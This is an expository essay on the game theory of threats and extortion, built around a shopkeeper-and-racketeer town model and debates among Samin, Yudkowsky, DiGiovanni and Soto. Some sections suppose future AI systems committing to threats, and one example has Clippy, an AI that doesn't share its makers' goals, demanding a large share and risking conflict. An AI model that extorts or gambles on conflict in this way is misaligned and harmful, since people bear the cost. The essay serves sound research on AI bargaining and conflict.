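Nowak and Sigmund also simulated a population that began with equal numbers of 100 strategies, in which the more successful ones spread. Strategies that nearly always defected did best at first, because many others were easy to exploit. As those others disappeared, a close relative of tit-for-tat took over. Much later, generous tit-for-tat replaced it and all the others. Forgiveness succeeded only after stricter strategies had removed the exploiters, which is a reason to be careful with it where extortion is common.

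Unlike this game, the shopkeeper's isn't symmetrical, but she can treat forgiveness similarly. If she lets a third of executed threats go unpunished, her penalty of 8 averages about 5.3 and the ceiling falls from 50% to 42%. In exchange, she will punish fewer innocent people and give a feud a chance to end. A player who uses Nowak and Sigmund's limit should stay a little below it, as with any other ceiling.

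### Is refusing an unfair offer a threat?

A responder in the ultimatum game who rejects $4 as unfair leaves both players poorer. Yudkowsky denies that this is retaliation, though it looks a lot like it. *Probabilistic Negotiation* reproduces a passage from his novel in which a teacher stops the lesson to repeat that the pupils are not supposed to hit back harder the harder someone hits them with an unfair price. Accepting with a certain probability is meant to leave neither side any reason to distort its own idea of what is fair. The pupils won't learn when to carry out real threats for several more years, because that subject is much harder.

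The rule costs a proposer who tries to keep $9 only about 41 cents on average, while a responder bent on retaliation would reject every such offer and leave him with nothing.

Critics reply that size doesn't matter. In the novel, a threat is something people do only because they expect the other person to respond to it, and rejecting $4 fits that description. The responder gives up $4 only so that proposers will offer her $5. If the proposer didn't care about money, rejecting his offer wouldn't lead him to offer more, and she might as well take the $4. A LessWrong discussion from July 2026, linked from *Probabilistic Negotiation*, is titled "Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?"

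The plain test from the first section supports the critics. This matters to anyone who never yields to threats, because a proposer who counts "I will reject less than $5" as a threat will ignore it. He offers $1, the responder rejects it, and both get nothing, even though both are following the policy that is supposed to protect them.

One defence of rejecting an offer is that the responder leaves a fair deal open to both players, while a threatener demands more than that. This works if the players agree on what is fair. But a responder who honestly believes she deserves $9 can use the same defence for rejecting $8.

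The responder can also say that she made her commitment long ago and is now only reporting it, but the proposer can say the same about his offer. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* imagines him thanking her for her list of probabilities and saying that he fixed his offer before he knew whom he would be playing. Another commenter points out that a responder who announces such a list has in effect taken over the proposer's position, so she can't call it unfair merely because he has done the same.

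A better way to separate the cases is to ask what each person would have if the two had never met. The proposer would have nothing, so a rejection leaves him no worse off, but the shopkeeper would have her shop, so the racketeer does leave her worse off.

| Act | Would it be worth doing if it influenced nobody? | Does it leave the other person worse off than if they had never met? |
|---|---|---|
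| The racketeer smashes the shop | No | Yes |
| The responder rejects $4 | No | No |
| The only supplier turns down a price that would still leave a profit | No | No |
| The bank repossesses a house | Yes | Usually no |
| The shopkeeper has the racketeer's car wrecked | No | Yes |

On this view, a policy of never yielding should cover only acts with a "no" in the first column and a "yes" in the second. The shopkeeper would refuse the racketeer but keep bargaining with the supplier, whose refusal is hard bargaining, though it may still be unfair. This also lets her distinguish destroying goods from declining to sell them, which the ROSE value couldn't do.

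Comparing an outcome with what would have happened if the parties had never met doesn't always show who is threatening whom. In chicken, neither driver would crash if they had never met, so each can accuse the other of threatening him by going straight. The comparison also gives odd results in long relationships. A supplier who suddenly stops deliveries may leave a customer worse off than if they had never met, because she built her business around him.

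The last row of the table shows a problem for retaliation. If the shopkeeper announces that she will wreck the car of anyone who smashes her shop, she is making a threat by either test. A racketeer who never yields to threats will ignore it, smash the shop and lose his car. If she refuses his threat because sensible people never give in, she can't expect him to give in to hers because sensible people respond to incentives.

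She avoids this problem if the punishment is worth carrying out for its own sake. If suing the racketeer would bring her more in damages than it cost in legal fees, then telling him she will sue is a warning rather than a threat, like the bank's letter to the borrower. Even a racketeer who ignores every threat has a reason to heed a warning.

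## How many threats are carried out under each policy

The calculations so far dealt with one racketeer at a time. A shopkeeper choosing a policy doesn't know which racketeer she will face, so she needs the average over everyone who might threaten her. The town of a hundred shops, each with its own possible racketeer, is a convenient example for calculating this average. The town model is simple arithmetic, and none of the works discussed here contains it.

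### Counting the smashed shops

Let *u* be the share of racketeers who are committed and *q* the probability that a shopkeeper yields. She tries to set *q* below the concession ceiling, but the ceiling differs between racketeers. If she retaliates with a penalty of 8, the ceiling is 1/2 for a racketeer who gains 10 from a payment and loses 2 by smashing the shop. For one who can sell the goods he extorts for 12, it is 10/22, or about 45%. If she yields 48% of the time, the second racketeer threatens her and the first doesn't. Let *m* be the share of responsive racketeers who, like the second, have a true ceiling below *q* and so threaten her. The town model also assumes that everyone who makes a threat carries it out if she refuses, so it leaves out bluffers.

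Under strict refusal, if everyone believes it, only the committed racketeers come, and all of them smash a shop. The number of executed threats per possible threatener is *u*. Under probabilistic concession, some responsive racketeers come too, but she refuses only some of the demands, so the number is

(1 − *q*) × [*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*].

Suppose ten of the hundred racketeers are committed and the shopkeepers yield half the time. Under strict refusal, ten shops are smashed. If *m* is 5%, an average of 4.5 of the ninety responsive racketeers also make threats. That makes 14.5 threats and 7.25 smashed shops, so yielding half the time loses fewer shops than strict refusal. If *m* is 20%, there are 28 threats and 14 smashed shops, which is worse than strict refusal.

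Concession leaves fewer smashed shops as long as

*m* < *uq* / ((1 − *u*)(1 − *q*)).

In the example, the break-even value of *m* is about 11%. The right-hand side is the odds that a racketeer is committed multiplied by the odds that the target yields, where the odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. At the ceiling, the odds of yielding equal what the racketeer would lose by carrying out the threat divided by what he would gain from a payment, which is 2/10 if the shopkeeper doesn't retaliate and 10/10 if she imposes a penalty of 8.

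The essay *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* uses the inverse of the same ratio, the threatener's gain divided by his loss, and suggests that extortion works well only if this is above 1. This inverse ratio is 5 for the racketeer and falls to 1 with the penalty. Probabilistic concession therefore has the most room for error where extortion is already least attractive.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* adds a counterthreat to the Alice and Bob example by giving Bob a button that destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his own. If he is certain to press it after she presses hers, her loss from carrying out the threat rises from $500 to $2,500, and his from $10,000 to $11,000. This raises the ceiling from 1/3 to 5/7. If one Alice in ten is committed, the break-even value of *m* rises from about 6% to 28%.

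The table shows the break-even value of *m* in the town for different numbers of committed racketeers when the shopkeepers yield at the ceiling for an ordinary racketeer.

| Committed racketeers | No retaliation, *q* near 1/6 | Penalty of 8, *q* near 1/2 | Penalty of 18, *q* near 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.4% | 2% | 4% |
| 5% | 1% | 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 2% | 11% | 22% |
| 20% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
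| 30% | 9% | 43% | 86% |

When committed racketeers are rare, concession loses its advantage if the shopkeepers misjudge even a few of the others. If 2% of racketeers are committed and there is no retaliation, this happens once one responsive racketeer in about 250 has a lower ceiling than the shopkeepers thought.

### Counting the losses

A count of smashed shops makes frequent yielding look too good, because it leaves out the payments. Each threat costs the target *qC* + (1 − *q*)*L* on average, so the loss per possible threatener is *uL* under strict refusal and

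[*u* + (1 − *u*)*m*] × [*qC* + (1 − *q*)*L*]

under concession.

Suppose a shop is worth 100 and a payment costs 10. With ten committed racketeers and *q* at 50%, the town loses 1,000 by refusing. By yielding half the time it loses about 800 if *m* is 5% and 1,540 if *m* is 20%. Per possible threatener, that is 10 against about 8.0 and 15.4. The comparison shifts with the value of a shop:

| Value of a shop (*L*) | Town's loss under strict refusal | Concession, *m* = 5% | Concession, *m* = 20% | Break-even *m* |
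|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 200 | 218 | 420 | 4% |
| 50 | 500 | 435 | 840 | 7% |
| 100 | 1,000 | 798 | 1,540 | 9% |
| 500 | 5,000 | 3,698 | 7,140 | 11% |

As the harm grows relative to the demand, the break-even value approaches the 11% found by counting smashed shops. If the shop is worth only twice the demand, yielding half the time is worse than refusing even when just one in twenty responsive racketeers has a low ceiling.

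These figures don't include the shopkeeper's cost of retaliating, and she can safely yield half the time only if she retaliates. With *m* at 5%, concession saves the town 65 if a shop is worth 50. The shopkeepers have to retaliate 7.25 times, so the saving disappears if each retaliation costs more than about 9. If a shop is worth 100, that limit rises to about 28.

The next table sets each policy against each type of racketeer, using the running example, in which a shop is worth 50.

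| Policy | Responsive racketeer who judges the shopkeeper correctly | Committed racketeer, or a responsive one who comes by mistake | A responsive racketeer comes if he puts the chance of payment above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always yielding | Comes, and she loses 10 | She loses 10 | 1/6 |
| Strict refusal | Stays away | She loses 50 | 1/6 |
| Strict refusal with a penalty of 8 | Stays away | She loses 50 and the cost of retaliating | 1/2 |
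| Yielding just under 1/6 of the time | Stays away | She loses 43 on average | 1/6 |
| Yielding just under 1/2 of the time with a penalty of 8 | Stays away | She loses 30 on average, and half the cost of retaliating | 1/2 |

The middle column shows what she gains by yielding sometimes. In exchange, she moves closer to the threshold in the last column.

### How far below the ceiling

So far we have treated *m* as fixed, but it rises as the shopkeeper yields more often. She chooses *q*, and the spread of the racketeers' true ceilings then determines *m*.

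Suppose the ceilings of the responsive racketeers follow a bell curve centred on 50%, with about two-thirds of them within 5 points of that. If she yields half the time, half of the responsive racketeers come, and the town loses about 27 shops. She does best by yielding about 36% of the time, when the town loses 6.5 shops, compared with ten under strict refusal. If the ceilings are spread three times as widely, she does best by yielding only about 13% of the time, and the town loses 9.2 shops, just 0.8 fewer than under strict refusal.

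The best value of *q* is so low because adding one percentage point to *q* saves, on average, only a tenth of a shop from the ten committed racketeers, while attracting one more responsive racketeer at *q* = 36% loses almost two-thirds of a shop.

If she knows nothing about the ceilings, so that any value from 0 to 100% is equally likely, yielding only some of the time never does better than both always yielding and never yielding. Yielding half the time would lose the town 1,650, compared with 500 for never yielding and 1,000 for always yielding. This supports Samin's advice to refuse when the threatener's payoffs are unknown, at least where committed racketeers are as rare as one in ten.

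Racketeers also have to estimate *q*, and they can be wrong even if she knows their ceilings perfectly. *Robust Commitments and Partial Reputation* (Muthukumar and Sahai, 2019) studies a player who commits to a random mixture of actions, and an opponent who has seen only a limited number of them and replies as if the frequencies he has seen were the true ones. In most games where the players' interests aren't directly opposed, if the best commitment is a mixture, it stops being the best when the opponent is even slightly uncertain about it. The paper's remedy is to move the commitment slightly inside the region where the opponent still gives the reply the player wants. The more actions the opponent has seen, the closer the player's payoff gets to the ideal.

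Suppose a shopkeeper can pay up to 50% of the time without attracting responsive racketeers, but they judge her rate from her last twenty decisions and come if she paid more than ten times. If she pays 40% of the time, about 13% of them will come by mistake, and the town will lose nearly 13 shops, more than under strict refusal. If she pays 30% of the time, fewer than 2% will come by mistake, and the town will lose about eight. If racketeers could see a hundred decisions, paying 40% of the time would be safe enough, and the town would lose about seven. Racketeers can't make this mistake about a shopkeeper who has never paid, because her record contains no payments.

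She probably can't profit much if some racketeers underestimate her instead. Muthukumar and Sahai show that a player can gain only a little by getting an opponent to respond mistakenly.

The two sides also lose very different amounts from a mistake near the ceiling. If she yields 49% of the time, a racketeer who comes loses 0.2 on average, while she loses about 30. So an opponent who is careless, or willing to lose a few coins to hurt her, can do a lot of damage. *Pure or Unstable* finds something similar in games with randomly chosen payoffs: when the best commitment is a mixture, the opponent has another equally good reply, and the difference it makes to the player who committed is rarely negligible.

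### When threateners doubt the target

A shopkeeper who never pays can't go wrong by misjudging the concession ceiling, but racketeers may still not believe that the shopkeeper will refuse. If they think the shopkeeper would pay with probability *b*, a threat is worthwhile for them when *b* is above the ceiling, which is 1/6 in the running example and 1/2 with a penalty of 8.

For instance, a racketeer who estimates *b* at 1/4 would gain 1 on average without the penalty and lose 5 with it. The penalty would still be just enough to deter him if he thought she would retaliate only one time in four.

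In the town model, retaliation helps a refuser mainly when people doubt that she will refuse. If everyone believes her, retaliation only costs her money, because the responsive racketeers already stay at home and the committed ones come regardless. If all the racketeers think she might pay a quarter of the time, then without retaliation all hundred come, and she loses a shop to each of them if she keeps her word. With retaliation, only the ten committed racketeers come.

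Doubt also affects a shopkeeper who yields sometimes, since racketeers may suspect that she will pay more often than she says. Suppose they all wrongly think that she will give in to a fifth of the demands she is supposed to refuse. A shopkeeper who claims to pay 40% of the time then appears to pay 52% of the time, because a fifth of the other 60% comes on top. The results for the town, with shops worth 50, are:

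| Policy | Apparent chance of payment | Racketeers who come | Shops smashed | Town's loss, before the cost of retaliating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict refusal, no penalty | 20% | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Strict refusal, penalty of 8 | 20% | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Yielding 30% of the time, penalty of 8 | 44% | 10 | 7 | 380 |
| Yielding 40% of the time, penalty of 8 | 52% | 100 | 60 | 3,400 |

The same amount of doubt brings out all the responsive racketeers under an unsupported refusal or a concession close to the ceiling, but not under the other two policies. With the penalty, the shopkeepers could yield up to 37.5% of the time before this much doubt had that effect. Real racketeers would hold a range of views, so the number of visitors would rise more gradually from ten to a hundred.

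If only some racketeers doubt her, refusal and concession can be compared as before. Let *d* be the share of responsive racketeers who doubt a refusal enough to come. Refusal then loses *u* + (1 − *u*)*d* shops per racketeer, and concession does better as long as

*m* < (*d* + *uq*/(1 − *u*)) / (1 − *q*).

With *u* at 10%, *q* at 50% and *d* at 5%, the break-even value of *m* rises from 11% to 21%. But most people who doubt a refusal would also doubt the stated odds, which would raise *m* along with *d*, so the higher break-even value doesn't mean that doubt favours concession.

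In a model of terrorism by Ghosh, Gratton and Shen (2013), too, a reputation for toughness works by preventing conflicts. Failed negotiations lead to a war of attrition, in which each side hopes to outlast the other and neither knows how stubborn the other is. The tougher the government appears, the less likely the terrorists are to start a conflict. But after a first attack, the government's expected outcome no longer depends on how tough it seemed. The town's refusers are in a similar position, since a reputation for refusing no longer helps a shopkeeper once a committed racketeer has arrived.

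### Why some threateners are committed

The value of *u* depends partly on how many targets each racketeer has. In the town model, each shop has a different racketeer, so smashing a shop doesn't scare anyone else into paying him. The essay *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters* considers one extorter with twenty targets, who can keep the other nineteen compliant by making an example of one that resists, and may even hope that one does.

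Smashing the shop would cost the racketeer 2 and protect 190 in payments, but only if the other shopkeepers pay. If all twenty refuse, he has no payments left to protect, so *u* can fall as more shopkeepers refuse.

The essay finds the reverse when one target faces many threateners. That target has a strong reason to refuse, even if refusing brings it great harm, because yielding to one threatener would encourage the others, and a threatener has no other victims to impress by hurting it. If there are many on both sides, the essay suggests that any of several fairly stable patterns could develop, and which one does may depend on chance. Shopkeepers in the town could then generally pay or generally refuse, and a single shopkeeper could do little to change that.

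Threateners may also commit because they don't know enough about their targets. In *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, DiGiovanni discusses how future AI systems might bargain, and argues that parties who are uncertain about each other may find the risk of conflict worth taking beforehand, even though conflict is costly to everyone in it afterwards. Each side also has a reason to limit how much its decisions depend on the other's, and if both do this, they may end up insisting on incompatible demands. DiGiovanni expects that smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict, and objects only to the common arguments for being confident that they will.

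### What the town model leaves out

The town model treats each threat as separate, but a racketeer who has been paid may come back or use the money to recruit another. If each payment leads in either way to *f* further threats on average, and the shopkeepers randomize again for each one, the totals under concession are multiplied by 1/(1 − *qf*). The totals under strict refusal don't change, because no one pays.

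In the case where concession did well, with *m* at 5% and *q* at 50%, the number of smashed shops rises from 7.25 to ten when *f* is about 0.55. The town's loss reaches the loss under strict refusal sooner. With shops worth 50, that happens when *f* is 0.26, meaning roughly one payment in four leads to another threat. If every payment leads to another threat, the shopkeepers keep paying until a roll of the dice results in refusal, so concession only postpones the damage. They lose 14.5 shops and 870 in total.

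*Threats and criminal deterrence in several dimensions*, which considers how the law can discourage threats, points out that every demand carries an implied promise to leave the victim alone if she complies. When victims don't believe this promise, they tend to refuse, and offenders make fewer threats. The paper also favours punishing offenders much more for carrying out a threat than for making one, because an offender with little more to lose by carrying out a threat is easier to believe. This gives the shopkeeper another reason to reserve most of her retaliation for racketeers who smash the shop.

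Racketeers could also respond to a low chance of payment by threatening something worse. Suppose one still demands 10 but threatens to burn down both the shop and the house next to it, which would make him lose 10 and the shopkeeper 250. If she still yields one time in six, he loses 6.7 on average, more than he would with the smaller threat. He gains only if the larger threat makes her pay more than half the time. *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats* also notes that threateners usually lose more by carrying out bigger threats, and concludes that they wouldn't necessarily choose the biggest one available. But if a committed threatener does choose it, the shopkeeper loses much more each time she refuses, which makes yielding more attractive, as the table of losses above shows.

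The last omission is partial concession, which needs a model of what each threatener would settle for. Sandler and Arce give one for a government facing a terrorist group that is either moderate or hardline. The government can't tell which, and has to make a single offer. A small offer satisfies moderates but not hardliners, who turn to violence that costs each side *V*. A large offer satisfies both, but the government then looks weak if the group would have taken less. If *B* is what peace with hardliners is worth to the government, it does better with the small offer as long as the chance that the group is hardline is no more than

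(large offer − small offer) / (*V* + *B* − small offer).

Suppose the large offer costs the government 10 and the small one 4, with *V* at 5 and *B* at 12. The small offer is better if the chance of hardliners is below 6/13, or about 46%. If that chance is 20%, the government makes the small offer and accepts a one in five chance of violence. The government takes this kind of risk more often when *V* is lower. If money from abroad reduces *V* to 1, the small offer is better up to a 67% chance of hardliners.

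In the model, a partial concession can leave the most violent people unsatisfied, but a government may still prefer it because the total cost is lower. The model can't be used to rank partial concession against strict refusal, because its government has to offer something. In the town, a small payment would also attract any responsive racketeer who found it worth the trip.

### What the ranking turns on

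Which policy leads to the fewest threats being carried out depends on how many threateners are committed, how well the target can estimate the ceilings of the rest, and how far the threateners believe a refusal. When the shopkeepers yielded half the time, the break-even share of misjudged racketeers was 2% if two racketeers in a hundred were committed and 43% if thirty were. Uncertainty about the ceilings cut the best probability of yielding from 36% to 13% and nearly erased the advantage over never yielding. If the racketeers doubted a refusal, a hundred shops could be smashed instead of ten, unless the shopkeepers also retaliated.

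It is hard to tell from the town's records why racketeers carried out their threats. If nineteen shopkeepers in a hundred refuse a demand and lose their shops, all nineteen racketeers may have been committed, or ten may have been committed while the other nine didn't believe the refusal. In the first case, a believable penalty of 8 would save no shops, though yielding sometimes might save several. In the second, the same penalty could save nine shops without any payment.

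## Whether threateners adapt to the target's policy

The break-even formula held the share of committed racketeers fixed. If sometimes yielding makes more people commit to their threats, the policy can lose its advantage even when the shopkeepers judge every responsive racketeer correctly. Shopkeepers who yield half the time lose half a shop, on average, to each committed racketeer, so they do better than strict refusers only if their policy less than doubles the number of committed racketeers. If they yield one time in six, a one-fifth increase in that number cancels the benefit.

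Samin thinks the right policy gives nobody a reason to commit. DiGiovanni and others doubt that threateners will always take the target's policy into account.

### Why Samin ignores the stone

Samin's *How to give in to threats without incentivizing them* has targets treat a committed threatener, or stone, like anyone else, so that nobody gains by becoming one. One commenter's example of a stone in the ultimatum game is a rock with "$9" painted on it. A responder who sees that the demand won't change takes the remaining $1, so the rock gets $9, more than a thoughtful player would.

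Graded refusal removes that advantage, because the rock then averages slightly less than the $5 a proposer gets by offering an equal split. But a responder who meets a real rock gets her $1 only about half the time.

For the same reason, Samin doesn't think it matters who commits first. Suppose a racketeer proves that he committed to smashing a shop unless its owner pays, and that he did so before she had thought about threats. If she pays because he was first, every racketeer will hurry to commit first. Samin thinks she should work out which response makes such commitments unprofitable and respond that way no matter when she learns of the commitment. The argument works if racketeers consider her response before they commit.

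### The objection to the Fair Policy

DiGiovanni challenged that assumption in 2023, writing about future AI systems. He criticized the common advice to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are, which he calls the Fair Policy. He argues that even if everyone who wants a fair bargain has the same bargain in mind, the policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other side sees it and makes the best reply.

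Agents that must commit before they can communicate would all adopt the policy only if they reasoned in nearly the same way and each took its own choice as settling what the others would choose. DiGiovanni gives several reasons to doubt that these conditions would hold. Agents may face important bargains before they reason very well. Even agents that accept the same theory of rational choice can model a situation differently or notice different evidence.

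The best way to bargain depends on whom one bargains with, so agents may not converge on one approach as they do on many other problems. An agent that has mostly met pushovers will have learned to demand a lot, and one that has mostly met stubborn opponents will have learned to be careful.

The opponent may instead adapt to the target's policy. DiGiovanni asks why a target should be confident of this when she has deliberately made her own policy independent of the opponent's so that nobody can exploit her. The opponent may reason the same way, conclude that many agents will comply with a demand that can't change, and make such a demand.

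DiGiovanni gives no numbers, but we can take some from Samin's game of chicken. Suppose a driver must decide in advance whether to commit to going straight. Some drivers he meets are pushovers, who always swerve for a committed driver. A few never swerve. The rest follow Samin's rule, so they toss a coin with any driver who agrees to it and swerve 97% of the time for any driver who doesn't. If he commits, his payoff is 5 instead of 2 against a pushover, 1.85 instead of 2 against a rule-follower, and −100 instead of about −4 against a driver who never swerves.

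| Drivers who never swerve | Committing pays if pushovers exceed (rule-followers swerve 97% of the time) | Committing pays if pushovers exceed (rule-followers swerve 90% of the time) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 71% |
| 1% | 35% | 79% |
| 2% | 66% | 87% |
| 3% | 96% | 95% |

If nobody else is committed, a driver needs only one pushover in twenty to make committing worthwhile. A few committed drivers change this quickly, because a crash between two of them is disastrous for both. This fits DiGiovanni's expectation that aggressive demands won't be the norm, since more kinds of agents will accept a fair demand. He adds that evolution tends to favour a taste for symmetric fairness. But he thinks possible minds vary too much for anyone to be confident that every AI system will find conflict too risky. In the example, two drivers who both believe pushovers are common and committed drivers are rare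 will both commit, and they will crash if they meet.

The last column shows that rule-followers can discourage commitment by swerving less often, but they then average −10.9 instead of −4 when they meet a committed driver. Swerving less often discourages commitment only if people deciding whether to commit know about the rule and take it into account.

A commenter on DiGiovanni's essay objected that an agent may refrain from a high demand without sharing its opponent's way of thinking. It might read the opponent's code and see that the demand would fail, or know from experience that most agents insist on something roughly fair. DiGiovanni replied that, by the same reasoning, an agent can see that its opponent is committed to a high demand and conclude that it should settle for less, and that insisting on fairness with everyone is risky if some agents are committed to high demands.

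### Does it help to ignore what one learns?

Part of the disagreement concerns updateless agents, which follow the policy they would have chosen before learning what situation they are in. In a comment on Martín Soto's essay *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, Yudkowsky rejected the idea that such agents fear information. He argued that they can learn anything safely because they respond to each fact as their earlier selves would have wanted.

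Soto agreed but said the problem arises before bargaining, when an agent has to choose how far its later actions will depend on what it learns about the other side. More dependence lets it respond better to some opponents but lets others exploit it. Which effect is larger depends on which opponents it expects, and agents with different expectations may choose policies that clash.

A comment on the same essay points out that a driver who refuses to swerve for a stone has in effect become one herself, and that two stones crash. Swerving 97% of the time makes a crash with a stone unlikely, but she can't tell from that how many other drivers have already turned themselves into stones.

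Yudkowsky expects superintelligent systems to solve this somehow. In the comments, Soto grants that such systems can usually be expected to manage tasks that look impossible to people, but argues that bargaining may be an exception. Making a Go program smarter helps it beat humans but not copies of itself. If bargaining is like playing against a copy, greater intelligence makes both sides better at finding agreements but also makes each better at getting a little more than its share, and which ability improves faster is an open question. Soto still thinks the agents' particular values and habits would probably keep most of their reasoning safe.

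### Friendly and Clippy

Yudkowsky's descending series of bargains was meant to let two sides with different ideas of fairness reach a bargain without conflict. DiGiovanni accepts that it does this without rewarding exaggerated demands, once both sides have agreed to use it. In his example of an agent that won't agree, Clippy, an AI that doesn't share its makers' goals, faces Friendly, an AI that does. Clippy refuses because it is confident that Friendly would back down without the procedure, and because it doesn't mind conflict very much.

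Clippy opts out because it thinks that if it joined, Friendly would know the worst conflict could no longer happen and would demand more. As an invented example of when this makes sense, suppose the two are dividing 100, a conflict would leave Clippy with 20, and Clippy plans to demand 80. It thinks Friendly would give in nine times in ten, so it expects 74 without the procedure. If joining only replaced the possible conflict with a bargain worth 40 to Clippy, Clippy would expect 76 and should join. But if joining also made Friendly give in only half the time, Clippy would expect 60 and should opt out.

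Friendly could promise not to raise its demands in response to Clippy joining. The promise is hard to verify, because Clippy would have to know what Friendly would have demanded if Clippy had stayed out. Whether it works also depends on what Friendly infers from Clippy's decision to join. DiGiovanni suspects that Clippy is overconfident that Friendly will back down, but says that this would need a separate argument.

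Clippy's refusal doesn't come from a disagreement about what is fair, so a better formula than the ROSE value wouldn't change it. DiGiovanni is therefore more interested in why an agent might reject every fair split than in new definitions of a fair split.

### The symmetry argument and what could break the tie

Someone at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organisation that studies conflict between AI systems, gave the most general form of the objection in a reply to Samin's essay. Targets and threateners both have to choose whether to let their strategy depend on the other side's. A shopkeeper who refuses every threat, however it came about, has a strategy that doesn't depend on the racketeer's, and so does one who follows Yudkowsky's rule for every threat. But a racketeer who threatens everyone who would be better off paying also has a strategy that doesn't depend on the shopkeeper's.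 She is inflexible because that makes threats unprofitable, and he is inflexible because that makes refusal unprofitable.

If the threatener and the target both try to stay flexible, each waiting to predict the other's choice before deciding, neither prediction ever finishes. One of them has to decide without knowing what the other will do.

Logic alone doesn't determine who wins, but the stakes can, and in the running example they favour the racketeer. He gains by committing to smash the shop if he thinks more than one shopkeeper in six will give in, so he can profit even when most refuse. The shopkeeper does better by committing to refuse than by always paying only if she thinks at least four racketeers in five will adapt to her. Retaliation with a penalty of 8 reduces his advantage, because he then needs half of the shopkeepers to give in.

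The commenter thinks there may be tie-breakers on both sides and mentions cooperation among targets as one that favours refusal. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests how such cooperation might work. Suppose Alice's button destroyed $1,000 belonging to each of ten people, instead of $10,000 belonging to Bob. If the ten act together, she can gain less from any one of them and still faces retaliation from them all. If they don't, she can threaten them one at a time. And if she threatens everyone at once, each has a reason to refuse and hope that the others pay. The essay doesn't confidently conclude that being split up helps targets overall.

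Almost everyone would benefit from measures that make extortion harder, as long as they don't know whether they will be threateners or targets. But the same essay notes that people can leave the work to others, and that anyone who becomes sure of being only a threatener loses interest in the measures. An agent might also refrain from extortion because it thinks that if it extorts others, similar agents will make the same choice and threaten it. DiGiovanni's doubts about shared reasoning apply here too.

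A threatener can show that he is serious by carrying out part of the threat, as when a racketeer breaks one of a shopkeeper's windows. He can't do this if the harm lies in the distant future, so a distant threat is easier to disbelieve. But he chooses whom to threaten, and will look for whoever seems most likely to yield, while the target can't choose who threatens her.

The reply to Samin also mentions an argument that agents who can read each other's intentions could avoid most of the harm from executed threats, even if they couldn't prevent the threats. The commenter was still not convinced that any of these considerations makes it safe to leave the problem alone.

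### Boulders and people who imitate them

Samin advises refusing when the other side's payoffs are unknown. A commenter objected that a driver who followed this advice wouldn't swerve for a boulder, or for a charging animal that can't reason about what drivers will do.

Samin answered that he had used "stone" to mean a player who behaves rigidly in a game with known payoffs. Drivers should still swerve for natural hazards. But if somebody became a boulder because some drivers swerve, a driver should treat the boulder as a threat, even if that person never thought about her in particular.

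Another commenter suggested looking for whoever benefits, because a threatener that acts like a rock during the encounter but enjoys the money afterwards is really a person. This test works well when the beneficiary is visible, but a skilful imitator will hide the benefit too.

A leak in the shopkeeper's roof costs 10 to repair and does 50 worth of damage if left alone. The leak may be an accident, or a dishonest roofer may have spent 2 making the hole to get the job. If she always has leaks repaired, every dishonest roofer in town will make holes. If she has one leak in six repaired, the roofers stay away, but each accidental leak costs her about 43 on average instead of 10. Always repairing costs her less unless dishonest roofers outnumber accidental leaks by more than about three to one.

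So she shouldn't treat every apparent accident as a possible threat, especially when she can yield to threats only rarely. It would be better to hire a different roofer. Samin hints at a similar solution when he says that people who can't tell animals from imitators could sometimes use a tranquilliser gun. Any response that prevents the harm without paying the person who caused it avoids the problem.

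Some cases fall between boulders and threats. An animal that charges at rivals doesn't choose to be stubborn, but if rivals usually retreat, animals that charge will leave more offspring and charging will become more common. Committed racketeers might spread in the same way if they earn more than others and recruits copy them. Samin's policy could therefore reduce the number of committed threateners over time without any of them reasoning about the target, though the targets would lose their shops in the meantime.

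### When the target can't see the demand clearly

Samin and DiGiovanni mostly assume that each side knows what the other has demanded. Real demands are often vague. Wolitzky (2023), in *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining*, gives examples such as a state building installations that may be civilian or military on contested islands, and a factory whose regulator can't tell exactly how much it pollutes.

In the model, a claimant takes some share of a pie. The responder sees only a noisy signal of the size of the claim and then accepts or rejects it. If he accepts, they divide the pie as claimed, and if he rejects, both get nothing. The claimant can take more than the whole pie, in which case accepting leaves the responder worse off than rejecting. Both players know each other's preferences.

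Disagreement is unavoidable because if the responder always accepted, the claimant would take more than the whole pie, and the responder would then do better to reject. In every equilibrium where they sometimes agree, the claimant takes exactly the whole pie, so the responder gets nothing whether he accepts or rejects. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, the responder accepts when his signal of how much the claimant took is below a cutoff and rejects when it is above. Taking a little more would give the claimant that extra amount whenever the responder accepts, but it would also raise the chance of a signal above the cutoff. At the right cutoff, the two effects balance. If the signal is too vague, no such cutoff exists, and the responder always rejects.

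Agreement becomes less frequent as the signal gets noisier. With normally distributed noise, Wolitzky reports agreement 70% of the time when the variance is 0.5 and 38% when it is 1. The 70% figure seems to be for a standard deviation of 0.5, because solving the model's equation with a variance of 0.5 gives about 56%.

Wolitzky's responder ends up with nothing because he can't commit to a policy. By the same equation, if he could commit to a lower cutoff that made half the pie the claimant's best choice, they would agree 38% of the time when the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 and 90% of the time when it is 0.1. He would get a share in both cases, but with the larger noise they would fail to agree so often that each side would average only 0.19 of the pie. The noise also serves the same purpose as the shopkeeper's die, because a larger claim is more likely to produce a signal above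 the cutoff.

A message from the claimant about how much he has taken doesn't help, because he would always send whichever message made acceptance most likely. A visible payment can help if it is big enough to cover the largest possible hidden overreach. Repetition also helps when both sides see the same signal. They can then play so that the responder risks permanent conflict if he ever lets a violation of the cutoff pass, and he can get a positive share. When the responder alone sees the signal, no strategy in a broad class can stop the claimant from taking everything, although patient players can make rejections rare. Where one rejection starts a permanent conflict, such a conflict becomes nearly certain in the long run.

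Wolitzky finds that when players take turns making demands, each does better if the other sees their demands clearly and they see the other's less clearly. Schelling noticed decades earlier that a person whom messages can't reach is hard to deter. Targets and threateners therefore both have a reason to avoid looking at each other's demands, much as DiGiovanni feared, and they will disagree more often if neither can see what the other is demanding.

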